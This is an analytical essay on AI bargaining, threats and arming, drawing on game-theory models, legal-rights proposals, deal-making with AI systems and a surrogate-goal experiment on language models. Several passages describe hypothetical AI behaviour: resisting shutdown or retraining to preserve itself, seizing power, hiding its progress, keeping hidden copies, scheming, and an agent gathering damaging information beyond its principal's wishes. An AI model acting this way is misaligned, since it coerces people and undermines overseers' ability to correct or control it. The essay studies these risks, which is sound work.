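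Capacity acquired for leverage is valuable because of how someone else will respond to it. One way to tell whether an AI wants a capacity for leverage is to ask whether it would still want it if the terms of every deal were already fixed. It might still want a hidden copy of itself as insurance. It would have much less use for control of a power grid it didn't need, and if it told the grid's operator about that control, leverage would be the most likely explanation. Harmful actions by AI agents in 2026 do not by themselves show that the agents were seeking leverage.

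Some assets, such as extra computing power, make an AI more capable and also improve its fallback if bargaining fails, so an AI could gain bargaining power without seeking it.

### Commit, wait or prepare

In June 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who dispute a resource. Each eventually commits to a *program*, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if they don't agree. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on half and fight if he refuses.

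In the model, T is the moment when both agents first know which program the other has chosen. After T, they state their demands. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. If they are not, as when Alice has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and Bob one for 70, each does what its program specifies for a failure, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

Before T, an agent can commit to limits on its program, such as never accepting less than half. It can also open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare, which covers everything else, including thinking longer and developing new capabilities. An agent can commit in stages, so it can learn more before settling on a full program.

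DiGiovanni doesn't model spending on weapons, but the set-up implies that agents may invest in the power to commit as well as the power to do harm. The distributor in the first section, for example, would have paid up to 3 for a way to commit itself to flooding the markets, because the threat would have added that much to its share.

Waiting to commit is also risky, because an agent that spends a month building weapons may find that its rival has already committed to taking 70 per cent. This favours committing early over arming, though both agents may then lock in incompatible demands.

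Alice could respond by closing her channel until she has chosen her program. Bob's early commitment then can't influence her choice, so he has less reason to make it. He also has less reason to build weapons, since weapons she doesn't know about can't make her lower her demands. But Bob can close his channel too, and then they may both demand too much.

A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested that such mistakes need not be disastrous if the agents commit to limited punishments. Suppose both want 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half point for every point its own share falls below 51. Both end up with 47 per cent.

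Because the model doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly, they could spend heavily on threats that win no concessions and then fail to agree. The model does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information, which rules out secret arming. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of the agents' developers. These omissions make it more useful for working out what could go wrong than for judging how likely that is.

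### Why AI could make threats more common

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe how an AI could threaten people directly, for example with the release of private information it had gathered through surveillance. It could also threaten an AI that works for them, by hacking it to limit its resources. If cyberattacks improve faster than defences, Hammond and colleagues expect such coercion to become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

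AI systems may gain much of the capacity to threaten at almost no extra cost. An AI that can find and repair flaws in software can also find flaws to attack, so a developer that pays for the ability to repair software also gets much of the ability to attack it. In the earlier models of arming, rivals had to give up production to buy weapons. If AI systems get their weapons as a by-product, they will waste less on arms, but cost will also limit the number of threats they can make less tightly.

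The balance of power could also shift within months if a new model or a large delivery of chips made an AI much stronger. People who expected this would have a reason to restrict the AI early, as a declining state has a reason to attack a rising one. The AI would then have a reason to hide its progress, and software is easier to hide than a nuclear reactor. If people couldn't tell a dangerous system from a harmless one, they might shut down both.

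AI could also make threats more credible. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better if the attacker can guarantee that victims who pay will get their files back. AI-controlled weapons might likewise carry out threats that depend on complicated demands. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to ensure that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons even if an attack had disabled its leaders. Such a threat may be believable only if no human can stop it, which gives a government a reason to give up control, even though a false alarm could then start a war.

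### Why AI could make threats less useful

Some of the same properties could help AI systems avoid arming, because one agent might be able to read another's code or run a copy of it to see how it behaves. An AI that could prove it was unarmed would give its rivals no reason for the mistaken attacks in the hidden-arming example. But Hammond and colleagues note that mutual inspection has yet to find practical applications. Inspection could also help an aggressor, because an AI that can prove it is unarmed may be able to prove that it will carry out a threat.

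AI systems might also keep agreements that people can't, such as a promise to forget a secret. Two systems able to commit to erasing what they learn could let each other inspect their weapons without giving away other secrets. They might also bind themselves to keep terms that later become inconvenient, which would address the commitment problem behind preventive war.

Developers can train their systems not to make threats, but it is hard to tell whether the training has worked. The AI in the apple game, for example, learned something its designers hadn't intended. Competition could also weaken the training, because some firms would prefer an agent that made threats if it got them better prices.

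People can also refuse an AI the money or access it needs to prepare a threat. But their supervision may be ineffective if events move quickly. Hammond and colleagues describe how an American missile-defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

### Bargaining for a firm or a state

When an AI negotiates for a firm or a government, the people in charge may want the leverage themselves. They already pay for patents, second suppliers and weapons, and AI could make such preparations cheaper. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gets many alternatives for almost nothing, while the restaurants lose other customers. Similarly, a purchasing agent could ask dozens of suppliers for detailed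 offers that it intends to use only as leverage against its current supplier.

The AI might also go further than its principal wants. An agent told only to get a firm the lowest price could collect embarrassing information about a supplier, and the firm might not find out until the supplier sued. Courts can still punish the firm, customers can leave, and managers can replace the agent. These restraints are weaker for states, which is why military uses of AI are more worrying than commercial ones.

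This is the easiest case to believe because it can arise even if the AI has no goals of its own, as long as its principal wants better terms and doesn't forbid every means of getting them.

### AI systems bargaining for themselves

The argument is more speculative for AI systems that bargain with each other to advance their own goals. If no court would enforce their agreements, they would be in much the same position as states. They could end up in an armed peace, with each spending resources on threats that cancel each other out.

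Advanced AI systems might also be better than states at avoiding incompatible demands, and perhaps at agreeing not to arm. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built from the same underlying model could find it easier to reason about each other. But similar systems could also share the same mistakes, and an agreement between them might harm people who had no part in it. There is no direct evidence yet of how such systems would behave, because the agents in experiments so far took their goals from prompts.

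### A misaligned AI and people

An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals people don't want it to have. Salib and Goldstein argue that under current law, a moderately powerful misaligned AI and the people around it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI is a company's property, and the company has good reason to replace it, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80 per cent. The AI has good reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if it no longer exists.

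In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. People attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, for example, and the AI attacks by permanently taking power from people. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this model, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Punishing the AI for bad behaviour wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. However, the model is about seizing control rather than bargaining. An AI in this position would want weapons to use, while an AI seeking leverage would prefer not to use them.

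Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. People could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better, which might leave people with 3,500 and the AI with 1,500. The AI would obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000. This wouldn't work if people could gain only 3,999 from an AI that didn't fight back, because giving it more than 1,000 would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI would also have little reason to trust the promise, because people would gain by breaking it later.

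They therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power. Each trade benefits both sides, so a long peace could become worth more than a victory that ended the trade. With the payoffs in the table, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to what each side gets from peace.

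Even then, peace would depend on trust. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side, each would prefer it only if it thought the other was less than 50 per cent likely to attack. At 9,000, each could tolerate a risk of up to 80 per cent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly finds that, in its model, peace is possible only while the AI expects to do worse by confronting people than by cooperating.

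An AI that armed itself to get better terms could destroy the conditions for peace. Suppose peace is worth 6,000 to the AI, and new weapons raise the value of a surprise attack from 5,000 to 7,000. The AI would now do better by attacking. People who saw this coming would attack first, even if the AI had wanted the weapons only to bargain.

### Would legal rights pay for weapons?

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with property could spend it on weapons, but they reply that the risk of war depends on whether the AI expects more from war than from peace. In one of their examples, war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both should prefer to split them evenly without a war.

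This explains why the two sides would settle, but not why they would avoid arming. In Skaperdas's model, if the surplus is split equally, each side in this example would spend 20 per cent of the disputed resources on arms. They would still settle, but each would be left with 30 per cent instead of 50.

Salib and Goldstein's better answer is to attach duties to the rights they would give AI systems. Courts could stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. An AI with these rights would have something to lose, unlike one that expects to be shut down anyway. The threat of punishment works only if people can detect the build-up, so Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems broad rights to privacy. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and unrestricted copying, either of which could change the balance of power too quickly.

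Other proposals would limit people's power to shut an AI down. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI should have an inalienable right to own its trained parameters and the computing resources it needs to exist. This would protect what the AI keeps if bargaining fails, but it would also take away people's main defence if the AI began building the means to threaten them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to reconcile rights with safety through due process. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that a temporary shutdown need not permanently harm an AI, so it may be easier to justify than deletion.

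Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that was better at every task might pay people to do less valuable work, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. This reason to pay people may not last if running another copy of the AI becomes cheaper than hiring a person. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights would do little good once AIs no longer had a reason to pay people.

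### Making deals with an AI

Developers could try to make deals with AI systems before any change in the law. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer a misaligned AI money or computing power if it works honestly or reveals evidence of its misalignment. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the AI only has to act as though it can make deals for this to work, even if it has no real feelings or desires.

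However, it is hard to know what to offer an AI system. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, but offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it raise its objection with Fish. The model may have wanted someone to hear the objection, or followed the cue that objecting was allowed.

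A deal with one copy of a model may not bind the others. The AI also has reason to doubt the offer, because researchers often put models in fake situations to see whether they misbehave. Even an honest offer may be a bad one. Peter Salib points out that an AI that reveals its misalignment invites its developers to modify it or keep it out of use, so the offer would have to make up for everything the AI could no longer achieve.

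Paying AIs to confess to scheming could also encourage them to scheme. Transformer gives the example of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which an AI might treat as a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Payments for disarming, like ransoms, can encourage new threats. If an AI can prepare a threat for 5 and expects people to pay 20 to remove it, the AI can expect to gain 15, even if it never wanted to carry out the threat.

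## Can bargainers limit the cost of preparing threats?

Rewarding an AI for disarming can give it a reason to arm, so bargainers need other ways to limit their losses from threats. They can try to spend less on the means of making threats, as two states do when they agree to scrap missiles. They can also try to reduce the harm when someone carries out a threat, as a city does by building shelters. These aims can conflict, because a party with less to fear from a fight may be more willing to prepare for one.

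### When unarmed peace holds

Some countries, such as Costa Rica and Iceland, have no army. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, ask when two rivals could live unarmed without a protector or a court to enforce the peace. They consider an agreement that lets each country keep what it has. Arms don't get a country a larger share under the agreement, so the only reason to buy them is to attack.

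Suppose two countries have resources worth 100 between them. Half of each country's resources are secure. The other half can be seized, but a war would destroy 60 per cent of it. If one country is unarmed, the other can win with very few weapons. If a country with 40 attacked an unarmed rival, it would keep its secure 20 and take the 40 per cent of the disputed 50 that survived the war, which is another 20. It would still have 40, so it has no reason to attack. A country with 30 would end up with 15 + 20 = 35, so it would attack.

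Peace therefore holds only if both countries have at least 40. If they start with 70 and 30, the richer one can secure peace by giving the other 10 in advance and keeping 60. Without the gift, both would arm and fight, and could expect only 40 and 20. The poorer country doesn't have to promise anything, because after the gift it no longer gains by attacking.

Gifts can't help if more than half of the disputed output would survive a war, because even two equal countries would then be tempted to attack. This is partly because the victim in this model has no time to respond. Garfinkel and Syropoulos note that this timing makes peace harder to sustain than in an earlier model by Beviá and Corchón, where countries arm only after choosing between war and peace.

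### What inspectors reveal

Countries could get that warning from inspections, but inspectors who can confirm that a state isn't arming may also learn how to defeat it. For example, an inspector who counts missiles finds out where they are. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. They find evidence for their argument in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalries between the world wars and in the Cold War.

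In the earlier arming example, 60 of a prize worth 100 would survive a war, and two equally strong states would get 50 each. Suppose a treaty would save each state 5 in arms, but inspections would cut one state's chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent. Its share would fall by 6, to 44. This loss would exceed the saving of 5, so the state would refuse the treaty.

### Help that makes war more likely

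Outsiders can also change the incentive to arm by helping one side or limiting the damage of war. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models a government bargaining with a challenger, such as a rebel group, that may have armed in secret.

Suppose they dispute a prize worth 100, and arming costs the rebels 10. Armed rebels would win a war 40 per cent of the time and the war would leave 70 of the prize, so they expect 28 from fighting. Unarmed rebels would win 10 per cent of the time and the war would leave 80, so they expect 8. The government offers either 28, which the rebels always accept, or 8, which armed rebels refuse. In equilibrium, the rebels arm 40 per cent of the time and the government makes the low offer half of the time, so war breaks out in 20 per cent of disputes. The formulas give these results for different kinds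 of intervention:

| What outsiders do | Rebels arm | War |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 20% |
| Raise the cost of arming from 10 to 15 | 40% | 30% |
| Save an extra 10 of the prize in any war | 53% | 23% |
| Raise armed rebels' chance of winning from 40% to 50% | 47% | 18% |
| Raise unarmed rebels' chance of winning from 10% to 20% | 29% | 24% |

Humanitarian aid that limits the damage of any war leads to more arming and more war. The government and the rebels expect a combined total of 90 with or without the aid, because the extra arms and fighting use up everything it saves. Aid that helps only armed rebels also leads to more arming, but it makes war less likely because the government makes the generous offer more often.

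An embargo that raises the cost of arming to 15 makes war more likely because the government makes more low offers. If it raised the cost above 20, the rebels would never arm and there would be no war. These results assume that each side correctly predicts how the other will adjust, but real rebels might simply buy more weapons when they are cheaper.

Now suppose inspectors have a one-in-four chance of finding out whether the rebels are armed, and they tell both sides what they find. The risk of war halves to 10 per cent, while the rebels arm as often as before. But the inspectors also expose rebels who haven't armed, and the government then offers them only 8. Once the inspectors succeed more than half of the time, the rebels do better by always arming. There is then no war, but the rebels spend 10 on arms every time. (The formula that Meirowitz and colleagues give still implies that the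 rebels arm 40 per cent of the time, but that doesn't fit the payoffs.)

If the inspectors always succeeded, the government could instead promise 18 to rebels who hadn't armed. That is as much as the rebels would get by arming, and the government would keep 82 instead of 72. But once the government knew the rebels were unarmed, it would rather offer them 8, so they would need some way to enforce the promise.

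### Talks and mediators

Direct talks can have a similar drawback. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two states that arm in secret and then try to divide a prize. Once the states have armed, talking makes war less likely because it reduces their uncertainty about each other's strength. But if they expect talks to prevent war, arming is less risky, so they arm more often. When arms are neither very cheap nor very expensive, the extra arming makes war more likely overall than it would be without talks.

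A mediator can avoid this by controlling what each state learns. Suppose a strong state would get 60 of a prize worth 100 by fighting a weak rival, and 40 by fighting a strong one. If it knew its rival was weak, it would refuse an equal split. A mediator can speak to each state privately, then propose an equal split in some disputes between two strong states and some between a strong state and a weak one. If a strong state offered this split thinks its rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, it expects 50 from fighting and can accept.

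This also makes arming less rewarding, because a strong state sometimes accepts 50 from a rival it could have beaten for 60. Meirowitz and colleagues show that the mediator who is best at preventing war also does the most to discourage arming, even though the mediator arrives after the states have armed. The states must follow the mediator's procedure and trust the mediator to keep their secrets, but the mediator doesn't need money, secret intelligence or the power to enforce a settlement.

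### Redirecting a threat

Other proposals try to make a failed negotiation less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For example, two AI systems could bargain as usual but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if they fail, instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out in its 2026 research agenda that the systems don't have to agree on which division would be fair.

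Another example is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal given to an agent so that others threaten that goal instead of what its principal values. Suppose the cheese-maker lets an AI agent negotiate for it. The distributor demands a payment of 12 and commits to flooding the weekend markets if the agent refuses. Flooding the markets would cost the cheese-maker 16 and the distributor 10. The agent pays 60 per cent of the time. The cheese-maker now tells the agent to be just as willing to pay if the distributor instead threatens to burn some of its own money.

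| Threat | Distributor's average gain | Cheese-maker's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flood the markets | 3.2 | 13.6 |
| Burn 10 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Burn 9 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

The cheese-maker loses less because burning the distributor's money doesn't harm the cheese-maker. If the agent takes a threat to burn 9 as seriously as the threat to flood the markets, the distributor also gains, so it has a reason to switch.

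The distributor also has to believe that the agent will respond this way. If it thought the agent would pay only 30 per cent of the time to stop it from burning 10, it would expect to lose 3.4 by making that threat and would threaten the markets instead. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists this credibility problem among the open questions, along with whether people could adopt surrogate goals or only AI systems could.

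The parties might also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use such improvements by default, but worries that the systems might first make hasty commitments that rule these improvements out. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Surrogate goals in language models

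*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could treat both kinds of threat alike. GPT-4 wrote the 101 scenarios, which the researchers then checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

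The researchers compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threats before they added the surrogate goal with how often it gave in to the surrogate threats afterwards. They tried four methods:

- They explained the surrogate goal in a prompt.
- They fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on examples of the responses they wanted.
- They split the task into three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
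- They used the same three prompts but fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

The third prompt leaves out any mention of surrogate goals because a model might be less willing to give in if the prompt indicated that the threat would do its user no real harm.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-prompt method close behind. The single prompt did much worse. The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios without surrogate threats to check whether the models had started trying to prevent money from burning in general. Their decisions changed by roughly these amounts:

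| Method | Change in the chance of acting to stop money burning |
|---|---|
| Three prompts | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused to answer questions more often. Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method had little or no effect on scores on such tests. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-prompt method overall.

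The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, an old model, training it on 69 scenarios and leaving only 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-prompt results cover only 55 scenarios. The models' original behaviour also depended partly on the prompt. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in about as often to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the prompt to prevent both problems.

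Each model could only give in or refuse. A real business might respond to negative advertisements with a campaign of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The scenarios also fixed the threats in advance, so the study doesn't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

### Do surrogate goals reduce spending on threats?

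A surrogate goal doesn't give the distributor less reason to prepare a threat, because surrogate goals are designed to leave the chance of a concession unchanged. The distributor's average gain is 3.2 whether it threatens to flood the markets or to burn 10, so it would pay up to 3.2 for the means to make either threat. If it could threaten to burn only 9, it would pay up to 3.6. This conclusion is an inference from how surrogate goals work, not an experimental result.

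They might even make threats cheaper to prepare. The distributor needs a stock of cheap cheese to flood the markets, but anyone with money can threaten to burn that money. If preparation were free, the gang in the earlier example would need only 9 per cent of its victims to pay, instead of 27 per cent, to make the threat profitable. The agent should therefore give in only to threateners who could have carried out the original threat, but the distributor would then still have the cost of buying the cheese.

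Simulated wars raise a similar problem. In the arming example, each state spends 15 on arms when a real war would destroy 40 of the prize. If the states agree to simulate any war but still divide the prize as if a real war would destroy 40, they each still spend 15. If the result of the simulated war becomes their fallback instead, each spends 25, because a simulated war destroys nothing and arms therefore have more influence on the settlement. Each then keeps 25 instead of 35, although the agreement was supposed to leave neither worse off.

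The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses a related danger, that agents will demand more if they expect a safe Pareto improvement to soften conflict. It considers requiring an agent to make the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. Applied to arms, this condition would limit each state to the arms it would have bought without the agreement. Compliance would be hard to verify, and the condition would only stop spending from rising, not reduce it.

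Reducing the spending requires something else, such as giving in less often. A surrogate goal can then limit the harm if this doesn't deter a threat. A victim who met the gang's demand of 100 only a quarter of the time still lost 250 on average if the gang made the threat by mistake, mostly from the harm that followed a refusal. If the victim's agent could redirect the threat to something harmless, the victim would lose only the ransom, an average of 25. The gang would still lose money on average if it had to pay for the same preparations.
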